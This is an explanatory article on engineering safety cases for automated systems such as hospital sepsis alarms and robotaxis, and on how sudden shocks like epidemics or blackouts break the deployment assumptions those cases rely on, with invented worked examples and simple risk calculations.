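# Safety cases and sudden shocks: what happens when the conditions an automated system was approved for stop holding

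## What a safety case is and where its assumptions sit

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a computer alarm that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the hospital's first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier and that nurses were reporting too many alerts. The alarm's makers had built it for a different mix of patients. The pandemic had changed that mix, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

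A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It does not try to show that the system is safe in general. A pandemic, a blackout or a war can change the setting within days, and the argument then covers conditions that no longer exist.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

The argument in a safety case is a series of connected claims. Each large claim rests on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test reports. Many engineers draw this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim is a "goal". A "strategy" describes the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it, and a "solution" points to a piece of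 evidence. "Context" fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. An "assumption" is, in the standard's words, "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". (There is also a "justification", which gives the author's reason for a claim or a step.)

Suppose a hospital writes a safety case for a sepsis alarm of its own. The example is invented, and much smaller than a real one would be:

- Goal G1: The alarm is acceptably safe for use on the adult wards.
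- Context C1, attached to G1: "Adult wards" means the twelve wards on the hospital's current list.
- Strategy S1, below G1: Argue over each way in which the alarm could contribute to harm.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: Future patients will resemble the patients in the test records.
- Goal G2, below S1: The alarm flags most patients with sepsis early enough for treatment to help.
- Solution Sn1, below G2: Report of a test on two years of patient records.
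- Goal G3, below S1: False alerts are rare enough that nurses keep answering the alarm.
- Solution Sn2, below G3: Log of nurses' responses during a three-month trial.

Suppose an epidemic fills the twelve wards. Both pieces of evidence are still sound, since the test still gives the same result and the log is still an accurate record of the trial. But A1 no longer holds, and it was the only reason to expect results from past patients to apply to present ones. Someone could audit the whole evidence file and find nothing wrong.

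The notation makes this easy to miss. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the entire argument below it, and the author need not repeat it further down. This keeps diagrams readable, but an engineer who opens the document at G3 sees a claim and its evidence with no sign that both depend on A1.

A failure of context is easier to see than a failure of an assumption. If the hospital installs the alarm on a children's ward, anyone who reads C1 can see that the case never covered children. When A1 fails, the alarm is still on the same twelve wards and the patients are still adults, so the claim still appears to apply.

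Engineers do not write down everything they rely on, either. G3 depends on having enough nurses to answer the alarm, since the trial ran on normally staffed wards, but no element in the example mentions staffing. A deployment assumption is any statement about the conditions of use that the safety case relies on but does not prove, whether or not it appears in the diagram. In the working group's own illustration of an assumption, an argument that engineers have eliminated all hazards rests on the sweeping statement that they have identified all the credible ones. The group also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

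### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases grew out of accidents, most of them British. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led to a licensing law, passed in 1959 and revised in 1965, that required nuclear operators to produce a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's public inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations to that effect came in 1992. Britain's railways came under a similar rule in 1994, after the King's Cross fire, the Clapham rail crash and the decision to privatise, and the Ministry of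 Defence made safety cases routine when buying equipment from the mid-1990s. In the English health service, makers and operators of health software must write a clinical safety case.

Driverless vehicles are the newest addition to the fields that use safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case and a safety management system. At the forum's March session, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on these, and on monitoring vehicles in service, than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the report carried by GlobalAutoRegs. Approval therefore depends more on the safety case's argument and the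 assumptions behind it.

Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it in people's heads. The airborne side of civil aviation does not require them and has extremely low accident rates. An official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft found safety cases that had become paper exercises.

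A safety case should be kept up to date, but in the petrochemical industry it often runs to several hundred pages, and Sujan and colleagues doubt that sites can sustain the effort without pressure from the regulator. A document that takes this much work to update will not keep up with conditions that change within days. This is part of the reason for the dynamic safety case, which ties claims to operating data so that a change in the data prompts a review of the claims.

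### The operational design domain

For an automated vehicle, the operational design domain (ODD) specifies much of the stated setting. It is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the vehicle to work. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) reproduces the standard definition, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD can be very small. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has given the example of a single fixed route on slow public streets, in temperate weather and daylight.

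The term has spread beyond cars. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, apply it to autonomous systems generally, including hospital robots. They treat the ODD as the basis for many of the assumptions behind a system's safety, and warn that the safety guarantees may not hold outside it.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), HORIBA MIRA's report for the UK's Department for Transport, uses three terms to distinguish the conditions a vehicle is designed for from those it meets. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the vehicle is designed to handle. The target operating domain is the actual route or area where an operator means to run it. The current operating domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. If the route includes a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 metres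 and the design does not allow for one so tight, the target domain falls outside the ODD, and someone can resolve the mismatch at a desk before the service opens. A mismatch between the ODD and the current domain shows up only on the road, and HORIBA MIRA accepts that some risk of one will always remain.

The international standard on ODDs, published in 2023, distinguishes design from deployment in much the same way. The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines the deployment side as the real-world conditions a driving system may experience, and notes that some of them may lie outside the ODD. But usage is still loose. FAME's entry for the ODD lists both "target operational domain" and "current operational domain" as synonyms, so it helps to check which one a safety case's author means.

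A sudden snowstorm shows how the scheme should work. HORIBA MIRA quotes Waymo's 2020 description, in which the vehicle detects that conditions have changed in a way that affects safe driving, comes to a safe stop and waits for them to improve. Engineers call that stable stopped state a minimal risk condition. The storm has taken the vehicle outside its ODD, but the safety case already included a plan for this.

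This plan doesn't catch two other kinds of failure. The first is a gap in training within the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car's traffic-sign detector. A rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the detector may never have learned it if it appeared in only a handful of training images. A shock can make a rare condition common, so that the system operates mostly in the part of the ODD where it had the least training.

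The second failure concerns how often conditions occur. An ODD specifies which conditions the system can handle but need not include their frequency. The share of use that falls under each kind of condition is a separate item, called the operating profile. A robotaxi's ODD may include junctions with a dead traffic light. If it does, each junction in a city where every light is dead is still within the ODD, even though no one tested the service as a whole in such a city.

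### What counts as a shock

A shock is a sudden change in society or its infrastructure, from outside the system, that alters many conditions of use at once. It need not be a surprise. Many planners expect epidemics and power cuts, though they don't know when they will happen. This distinguishes them from the "black swan" events that HORIBA MIRA mentions, which people had failed to foresee or thought impossible.

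Gradual drift can take conditions just as far from the original ones as a sudden shock, but it leaves more time to respond. Finlayson and colleagues cite statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. As doctors prescribed them more widely, models that predicted heart disease from older data began to give the wrong risks. A hospital that checked its models once a year would have had a fair chance of catching that, but yearly checks are too infrequent for a change that takes three weeks.

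A shock changes the conditions of use for a whole fleet of robotaxis in the same hour. A child running into the road is sudden and dangerous, but the conditions of use stay the same, and the safety case has to allow for such events because they are a rare part of ordinary driving. The child also affects only one vehicle, so whoever helps vehicles in trouble has a single call to handle.

An attack differs from a shock because someone chooses it. An attacker looks for the weak point and tries again when a defence holds, so the frequency of past failures is a poor guide to the next one. The effects of an attack and a shock can look identical. HORIBA MIRA recommends that a vehicle which uses wireless data should stay safe if the signal disappears or becomes corrupt, whether by accident or by malice. The distinction depends on whether the system itself was the target, so the same event can be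 both. If saboteurs bring down a power grid, that is an attack on the grid but a shock to a robotaxi company whose streets have gone dark, as any other blackout would be.

A heatwave is harder to classify. One within the range of recent summers counts as weather, because the ODD should cover the temperatures and the hospital's records already include patients with heatstroke. One well beyond that range is a shock, because it may fill the wards and strain the electricity supply while keeping staff at home with children whose schools have closed. The distinction depends on how many of the things the safety case relies on have changed together, not on a particular temperature, so some heatwaves will fall in between.

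A national holiday is part of the normal conditions of use, even though it changes traffic, hospital admissions and the number of people on shift overnight, because it is on the calendar, it recurs, and any full year of data includes it. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar distinction in their checklist for hospitals, which lists seasonal patterns separately from new diseases and other unexpected events. For seasonal patterns, they suggest remedies such as using a different model for each part of the year. For unexpected events, the remedies include switching the model off for a time. If a company tests its service from February to May and the first public holiday after that overwhelms it, the testing was at fault. A day of national mourning that a government announces three days ahead is harder to classify, but it probably counts as a small shock.

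### Dataset shift

If the system contains a model that learned from data, a shock often causes dataset shift, which is a difference between the data developers used to build or test the model and the data it receives in use. Finlayson and colleagues use the term only for a mismatch that makes the model perform worse. The broader definition is more useful for a safety case because it leaves open whether a given change does any harm.

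There are three main kinds of distribution shift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while each outcome still looks the same, as when pneumonia becomes more frequent in a hospital but its appearance on X-rays doesn't change. Concept shift is a change in the relation itself, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, where what counts as local news depends on where the newspaper is.

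The terms vary here too. That paper uses "prior probability shift" for label shift, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class, which is closer to what a new disease does to a diagnostic model. More than one kind of shift can also occur at once. Hodge and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route has closed, which they note could shift the inputs, the labels or both.

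Dataset shift covers only changes in the data the model receives. In the invented hospital, the alarm could still pick out the right patients as well as it did in the test while a third of the nurses were at home ill. Claim G3 would then fail, and a check on the model's accuracy would not reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues make the same point about real wards, where even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

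## Which conditions of use a safety case takes for granted

A hospital alarm depends on many outside conditions, including nurse staffing. Deployment assumptions fall into roughly six kinds: the volume and pattern of use, the population served, the physical surroundings, the capacity of the human backup, the infrastructure, and the baseline used to judge the system safe. Some assumptions fit more than one kind.

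### Six kinds of assumption

A robotaxi company's safety case might include the sentence "The fleet will make at most 3,000 trips a day, and fewer than 1 in 200 will pass a dead traffic light." A rail strike could push the volume of use above the first limit, and a blackout could change the operating profile by putting far more trips through dead lights. Some hazards grow with the fleet. One car stopped in its lane is a nuisance, but thirty on the same few streets can hold up a fire engine. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, argue that nobody can assess how far to trust a vehicle until its developers have described what people will use it for. They want early trials to reflect the stricter requirements a vehicle must meet if it is to become a key part of a city's transport.

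For a medical system, the sentence about population might be "Patients will resemble those in the test records in age, illness and treatment." Developers can sometimes be more precise. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a tumour detector that is valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because of gaps in its training data. Software can easily check a patient's age, but it is much harder to check for a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their records. For a vehicle, the population includes people on the street. Hawkins and colleagues advise the developers of a shuttle bus to list children and adults separately. An emergency that closes the schools would change the mix on a weekday morning.

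A safety case may assume that the streets in the service area match the latest map, which is true on most days but not after an earthquake. Smaller changes to the surroundings matter too. A robot that relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent wall, so Hawkins and colleagues want the description of an office robot's surroundings to include what the walls and doors are made of. If a hospital hung plastic sheets between beds during an epidemic, such a robot might miss them, and the floor plan would not show them.

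For human backup, a safety case might assume that a remote assistant will answer every request within 30 seconds. This holds only while few vehicles need help at once. A shock can multiply requests on the same day that it stops assistants from getting to work. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that detects it has left its intended conditions but has no operator to hand over to. Continuing to operate may then be the safest option left.

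For infrastructure, the assumption might be "Mains power, the mobile network and satellite positioning will be available throughout service hours." Each may be reliable in normal times, but the mobile network needs mains power, so the two can fail together. The cause of a failure can also be somewhere other than where the system is operating. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a line of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco in 2023, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. They also ask what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power to traffic lights.

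The easiest condition to overlook is the comparison baseline, as in the claim that "the service causes fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the same streets." A shock can make this claim false without any change in the robotaxis. If a curfew takes drunk drivers off the road, the human injury rate may fall below the robotaxis' rate. If people speed on empty streets, the human rate may rise, and the robotaxis will look better than before. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and its former rival Cruise both relied mainly on this comparison in presenting their safety to the public, although a comparable baseline is hard to establish even in ordinary times. Similarly, if a nurse shortage makes a hospital's ordinary care worse, a warning tool can still beat that care while missing more patients than it used to.

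### Where published methods ask for these assumptions

SACE, the University of York's guidance, has a stage on the operating context. Developers define what the system will do on its own and then write an Operational Domain Model, a more general name for an ODD. Hawkins and colleagues require this model to state the developers' assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will operate. Someone must then check that the model has the right scope and level of detail. The safety case must include a claim that the model covers every feature of the surroundings that could affect safety. Developers also describe the scenarios the system will meet, which they can compare with data from systems already in operation.

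A later stage of SACE deals with operation in conditions outside the model, including sudden changes. Developers describe the relevant features of those conditions, look for hazards in them and choose a strategy for keeping the risk low. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people can analyse only the conditions they can imagine.

SACE has some large exclusions. It covers work done before deployment, but not how to manage safety afterwards. It focuses on a single system, whereas the load on a team of remote assistants depends on the whole fleet. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the baseline must come from elsewhere.

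Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates at Adelard, a London consultancy, for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They want developers to record and review their assumptions about how bystanders behave, for example that pedestrians always use the crossing. They also point out that a vehicle may rely on roads, telecommunications, positioning and maps that its owner does not control, and that many vehicles may compete for the same limited resources.

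The Adelard templates are weaker on sudden change. Hazard analysis should include the loss of outside infrastructure, but it has to cover only "credible causes", and developers may leave out very unusual events if they justify doing so. In a separate template for changes after deployment, Bloomfield and colleagues expect the surrounding infrastructure to change slowly, mostly through new standards and regulations, whereas a blackout changes it in a second. They leave the division of work between people and software to future research.

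UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, first issued in 2020. Each of its requirements has a list of "prompt elements" for developers to consider. The scope of the third edition (UL, 2023) includes infrastructure, services and support processes if safety depends on them. One of its examples is a fire scene with crowds in the road, hoses, damaged pavement and traffic lights without power. A vehicle need not provide full service there. Its developers may exclude such conditions from the ODD, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

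UL illustrates this duty with snow. Suppose the ODD excludes snow, but some falls unexpectedly during a trip. The developers argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane and, with evidence, that snow is so infrequent in that area that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable. In an unusually snowy winter, the vehicle would behave the same way, but snow would no longer be infrequent enough to justify accepting the risk. The same argument would work for dead traffic lights until a blackout made them common.

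Under UL 4600, developers also need safety performance indicators, measurements that include checks on whether the safety case's assumptions are true (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). But the standard does not cover how to ensure that a human supervisor is available and able to take over, whether remote operation is safe overall, or how much risk society should accept.

Of the three methods, SACE gives the most practical advice on human backup. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver who takes over from an automated car may need about 35 seconds to steer steadily, and they warn that people who rarely intervene lose the skill. These warnings concern one person taking over one system, but a robotaxi company also needs to know how many vehicles its assistants can help at once.

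### Why the important ones go unstated

The most dependable conditions are the least likely to appear in a safety case, because engineers tend to write down the conditions that gave them trouble. If rain stops three days of road tests, it will be in the operational design domain (ODD). But when the power stays on throughout development, nobody has a reason to mention it, and nobody learns what the system does without it.

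Other assumptions are about another organisation's work. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle electronics and software, divides road transport into the vehicle, the people in it, and the road network with its supporting services. The whole can be unsafe even if each part has a sound safety argument, because one organisation may have made a false assumption about another. A robotaxi company might assume that the mobile network will keep working through a power cut, while the network's engineers planned for only four hours of battery power.

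No organisation is responsible for checking that these assumptions fit together, and MISRA reports that nobody knows how much checking happens in practice. Each organisation could help by publishing its main assumptions about the others, but MISRA considers this unlikely in a competitive industry that guards its intellectual property.

Relying on test data also brings in unstated assumptions. A log of remote assistants' response times, for example, probably doesn't record that every desk was staffed during the test, or that no more than two vehicles ever called at once.

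### A good record under different conditions

A long record of safe operation has the same weakness. *Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) discusses the argument that a component must be safe because it has run for very many hours with very few dangerous failures. Companies in the process industries have used this argument to bring existing components under new safety standards. Robotaxi companies use a version of it when they argue that enough safe driving with a human safety driver justifies removing the driver.

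A safety argument fails if the new conditions differ from the old ones in a way that matters for safety. The difference can be as small as a change in timing or an input value outside the old range. The classic example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation system that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, and a number in the software became too large for the space set aside for it. Ariane 5 did not need the function that failed, but the engineers had left it in place to avoid qualifying the component again.

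Koopman, Kane and Black allow people to rely on field experience, provided they explain how they will handle operation outside the conditions in which they gained it, for example by detecting a change in the surroundings or by limiting where the system runs. Some risk will remain, because designers may not realise which assumptions they are making.

With Ariane 5, people decided to move a component into new conditions, and that decision gave them an opportunity to review it. A sudden shock changes the conditions without any such decision. When a blackout hits, robotaxis are on the same streets with the same software, so there is no reuse plan for an engineer to sign. A million safe miles driven with working traffic lights is very poor evidence about safety in a blackout, even though it is good evidence about safety in normal conditions.

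UL 4600 sets no minimum number of test miles. Developers have to base their safety argument on a combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing, as UL Solutions explains in *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*. Simulation can include a city without power, but only if someone thinks to include that scenario.

### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

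Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic criticism that a team asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Her criticism applies strongly to deployment assumptions, because a team that expects its alarm to work has little reason to imagine a ward with half its nurses missing.

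Supporters of safety cases reply that the author can build this kind of challenge into the case. In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues do this with "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. For the claim that a remote assistant answers within 30 seconds, a record of ten-minute waits during a power cut would be a rebutting defeater, because it suggests the claim is false. The trial never had more than two calls at once, which would be an undercutting defeater because it weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is wrong. Reviewers can also enter personal bias as a source of doubt, or write a "counter case" that tries to refute the claim.

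In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where experts, some from outside the project, looked for defeaters. One doubt they list about safety requirements is that nobody can identify every hazardous event. To mitigate this, they suggest using simulation models to search for accident sequences.

This is a reasonable reply, but it answers only part of Leveson's criticism. The aim is to turn each defeater into an ordinary claim by finding enough evidence against it, and a team that wants approval may decide too soon that it has enough. Independent reviewers have less reason to hurry, though they may also assume that the electricity supply will hold. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that if the review panel is questionable, its list of doubts is too. They report that the templates were well received, but this is not evidence that the resulting safety cases miss fewer hazards.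 A night-shift nurse or an engineer from the electricity company may be more useful for reviewing deployment assumptions than another safety specialist.

### A worked example

An invented hospital wants to use an early-warning tool on its adult wards. Every hour the tool reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level from the electronic record, and estimates the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. If the chance is above 10%, the tool sends a message to the phone of an outreach nurse, a specialist who visits patients whose condition is getting worse. A short version of the safety case might read:

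- Goal G1: Patients on the adult wards are at least as safe with the tool as they were with nurses' usual rounds alone.
- Context C1, attached to G1: "Adult wards" means the eighteen wards on the hospital's current list.
- Strategy S1, below G1: Argue over three ways in which the tool could contribute to harm: it misses a patient, help comes too late, or it stops working and nobody notices.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: Future patients will resemble those in the test records in age and diagnosis.
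- Goal G2, below S1: The tool flags at least 80% of the patients who go on to need intensive care.
- Solution Sn1, below G2: Report of a test on 40,000 past admissions.
- Goal G3, below S1: An outreach nurse sees each flagged patient within 30 minutes.
- Assumption A2, attached to G3: Two outreach nurses will be on duty on every shift.
- Solution Sn2, below G3: Response times from a six-month trial.
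- Goal G4, below S1: If the tool stops, ward staff notice and return to paper charts.
- Assumption A3, attached to G4: Interruptions to the hospital's computer network will last less than an hour.
- Solution Sn3, below G4: Reports of two practice shutdowns.

The author has stated three deployment assumptions. A reader can find at least six more by asking, for each claim and piece of evidence, what was true of the hospital at the time.

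| Deployment assumption | Kind | Stated? | What could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the test records | Population | Yes (A1) | A new disease fills the wards |
| Two outreach nurses are on every shift | Human backup | Yes (A2) | Nurses fall ill |
| Network interruptions last less than an hour | Infrastructure | Yes (A3) | A power cut outlasts the generators' fuel |
| The tool flags about nine patients a shift, as in the trial | Volume of use | No | Sicker patients raise the number to thirty |
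| Nurses record new readings at least every four hours | Pattern of use | No | Staff enter infectious patients' rooms less often |
| Intensive care has a free, staffed bed | Human backup | No | Other patients fill the unit |
| The eighteen wards keep their layout and equipment | Physical surroundings | No | The hospital splits wards to separate infectious patients |
| The public mobile network delivers the messages | Infrastructure | No | The network loses power or becomes overloaded |
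| Usual rounds remain as thorough as before the trial | Comparison baseline | No | Staff shortages make rounds shorter |

The gaps exist for familiar reasons. The number of flags and the frequency of readings are hidden in the data, the mobile network belongs to another company, and the wards and rounds had not changed for years. A claim can also fail even when the stated assumption supporting it holds. With thirty flags a shift, both outreach nurses may be on duty, as A2 requires, and still reach patients too late.

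The most damaging assumption is that patients who need intensive care are admitted to it. In the test records, a patient "needed intensive care" if the unit admitted them. When the unit is full, patients who get worse stay on the ward and are recorded as not having needed it. The tool will then appear to raise more false alarms, even though many of its warnings are right.

The hospital can write some of the missing assumptions in a form someone can check, such as "The tool flags no more than fifteen patients a shift", and ask the head of the outreach team to look at the figure every morning. It cannot do this for the mobile network, which it doesn't run, but it could ask the network company how long its masts work without mains power, or give the outreach nurses radios.

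## How a shock changes the risk that was calculated

When a deployment assumption fails, someone has to work out how much the risk has changed. A safety case may give the risk as a single figure, such as the number of harmful events per million miles. That figure is an average over all the conditions in which the system operates. With n conditions, the total risk R is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

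where pᵢ is the share of use that falls in condition i, and rᵢ is the risk in that condition. The list of shares is the operating profile. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, uses this sum for the chance of an accident per mile, and treats all the miles within one condition as equally risky.

### An average over conditions

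A shock can change the share of miles driven in each condition, the risk in each condition, or both. Suppose a robotaxi service drives 99.9% of its miles in ordinary conditions, with 0.1 harmful events per million miles. The other 0.1% are through junctions with dead traffic lights, where the rate is 10 per million. The average is 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.11 harmful events per million miles. If 40% of the miles go through dead lights on the day of a blackout, the average rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.06. That is about 37 times higher, even though the vehicles handle both conditions as well as they did the day before.

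If the risk at dead lights doubled to 20 per million, the average on an ordinary day would rise from 0.11 to 0.12, and probably nobody would notice. In the blackout it would rise from about 4 to about 8. Popov points out that an assessor judged on the average will be tempted to work on the common conditions and neglect the rare ones. Doing so is reasonable as long as the operating profile is stable.

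The two kinds of change are often connected, because the risk in a condition can depend on how many vehicles are in it at once. If 20 remote assistants each need three minutes per call, together they can handle 400 calls an hour. Vehicles hardly wait at 40 calls an hour, but at 1,000 the queue grows by 600 every hour, and a vehicle that calls at the end of the first hour waits 90 minutes. The company measured its figure of 10 per million when assistants answered at once, so it has not measured the risk when vehicles have to wait.

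An average can hide poor performance in a rare condition in real data too. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on a public collection of driving images and tested how many people it found in a separate set of images. It found 65% of the 24,650 people overall, 65% of those in clear daylight, 58% of those on rainy nights, and 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people were less than 0.1% of the total, so the overall figure would still have been 65% if the detector had missed them all.

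With only 22 people in the fog sample, the detector's true success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Missing a person in one image also doesn't mean the car will hit them, since it takes many images a second. But a week of fog would put the detector in a condition where it does worse and its developers have almost no data.

### What an accident-free record can support

Suppose a different fleet has driven N miles without a harmful event. If its true rate were r per mile, and each mile were independent of the others, the chance of such a record would be (1 − r)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−rN) for small r. This chance drops below 5% when rN is more than about 3, so statisticians take 3/N as the 95% upper bound on the rate. They call this the rule of three.

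For 100 million miles, the bound is 0.03 harmful events per million miles. But if only 100,000 of those miles went through dead traffic lights, the bound for dead lights is 30 per million. If 40% of miles then go through dead lights, putting both bounds into the formula gives about 12 per million, which is 400 times the figure for the whole record. The true rate may be far lower, but the company cannot show that from its mileage. To lower the bound for dead lights to 0.03, it would have to drive 100 million miles through them. If one mile in every thousand goes through dead lights, that would take 100 billion miles in total.

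Mileage is rarely the only evidence, and Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine it with the rest. The assessor starts with a "prior", which describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and revises it as data come in. If the prior is too optimistic, the system can look safer than it is. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk. The assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering target, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them.

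This method can require much more evidence after an accident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to a fleet with 43 deaths on its record and finds that, to support the same claim, the fleet needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as under the other methods. In a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called the method too brittle to be useful after even one or two accidents. With no accidents, Popov found it slightly more optimistic than a method that treats each driving condition separately.

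A cautious prior gives no protection against a change in conditions, which is the bigger problem in a shock. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explicitly assume that each observation comes from "a stable operational profile and a fixed operational slice". A slice might be dry city streets by day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. They also found that an assessor who tries to use coarse logs conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, for example when a log records that a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard.

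### Updating the estimate when conditions change

Popov's own method is multivariate, meaning it estimates an accident rate for each condition as well as the operating profile. The miles driven in each condition update the profile, whether or not there was an accident. The miles and accidents in a condition together update the rate for that condition. The formula then combines the rates with the profile.

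In one of Popov's invented examples, five vehicles each drive 100 miles without an accident. Popov starts from the belief that 10% of miles fall in the most dangerous of five conditions. One vehicle spends 45 of its 100 miles in that condition, which raises the estimated share for that vehicle to 27.5%. On Popov's inputs, which are deliberately high, the vehicle's expected accident rate rises from about 2.3 to about 3.0 per thousand miles, even though the estimated rate in each condition falls slightly because there were no accidents. If the method had used only one overall accident rate, those 100 miles would only have lowered the estimate.

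Vehicles can also share data. If the same vehicle keeps its own profile but uses accident rates based on all 500 miles, its expected rate is about 2.6 per thousand. Popov proposes this arrangement for real fleets so that a company can warn the vehicles whose conditions have become too dangerous without recalling the whole fleet.

However, the profile changes too slowly to reflect a sudden shock. Popov adds the new miles to the old ones and weights them equally. A vehicle might have driven 100,000 miles, 100 of them through dead traffic lights. On the day of a blackout, it drives another 100 miles, 40 of them through dead lights. The estimated share of miles through dead lights rises from 0.1% to 0.14%, while the actual share that day is 40%.

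Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, provide a second example of this lag. They describe an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway, and they divide its current estimated risk by the risk in the approved safety case. They start with an estimate that something obscures the markings 5% of the time, and give it the weight of 200 taxi operations. When the markings are obscured in four of the next ten operations, the estimate rises only to 6.7%. A backup's estimated reliability also falls, from 75% to 71%. Together these changes raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway by 49%, but the risk stays in the "low" category. If a sandstorm had just covered the markings, 40% would be a much better estimate than 6.7%. Denney and Pai designed the method for gradual drift over many operations and treat risk during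 a single trip as a separate problem.

A company can avoid the lag by choosing the profile instead of waiting for the data. Popov suggests that a company moving into a new region could combine its existing accident rates with the profile it expects there. It could do the same for a blackout by setting the share of dead lights to 40% and checking whether it could accept the result. The company can do this check in an afternoon, before any blackout happens.

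The calculated risk is only as accurate as the rates used for each condition, and the rate for a rare condition may rest on very little data. Assigning miles to the wrong condition can also distort the rates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day detections as fog, even small amounts visibly inflated the estimate for fog because there was so little real fog data. Popov's main calculations also assume that learning about the rate in one condition reveals nothing about the rates in others. Without that assumption, very high total risks become more likely. Nobody has yet tested the method on real accidents, because Popov found no public database in the United States, Britain or Germany with enough detail.

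### When safeguards fail together

Many safety cases rely on two safeguards, so that one still works if the other fails. Suppose each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million.

If a shock arrives on one day in 1,000 and each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, both fail on a quarter of those days, even if one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail that day. The joint rate is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 in 10,000 days, which is 250 times the rate under independence.

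The record of each safeguard can look the same in both cases. If a safeguard fails on half of shock days and on one in 2,000 other days, it still fails on about one day in 1,000 overall. An auditor who checks the two records separately will find nothing unusual. To see the connection, the auditor needs days on which both safeguards failed, and these come about once in eleven years. A three-year trial has a one-in-three chance of including no shocks.

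Engineers call this common-cause failure. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* deals with a model that has the same structure, which W. E. Vesely proposed for nuclear plants. In the model, each component has its own constant failure rate, and "common cause shocks" can also make several components fail at once.

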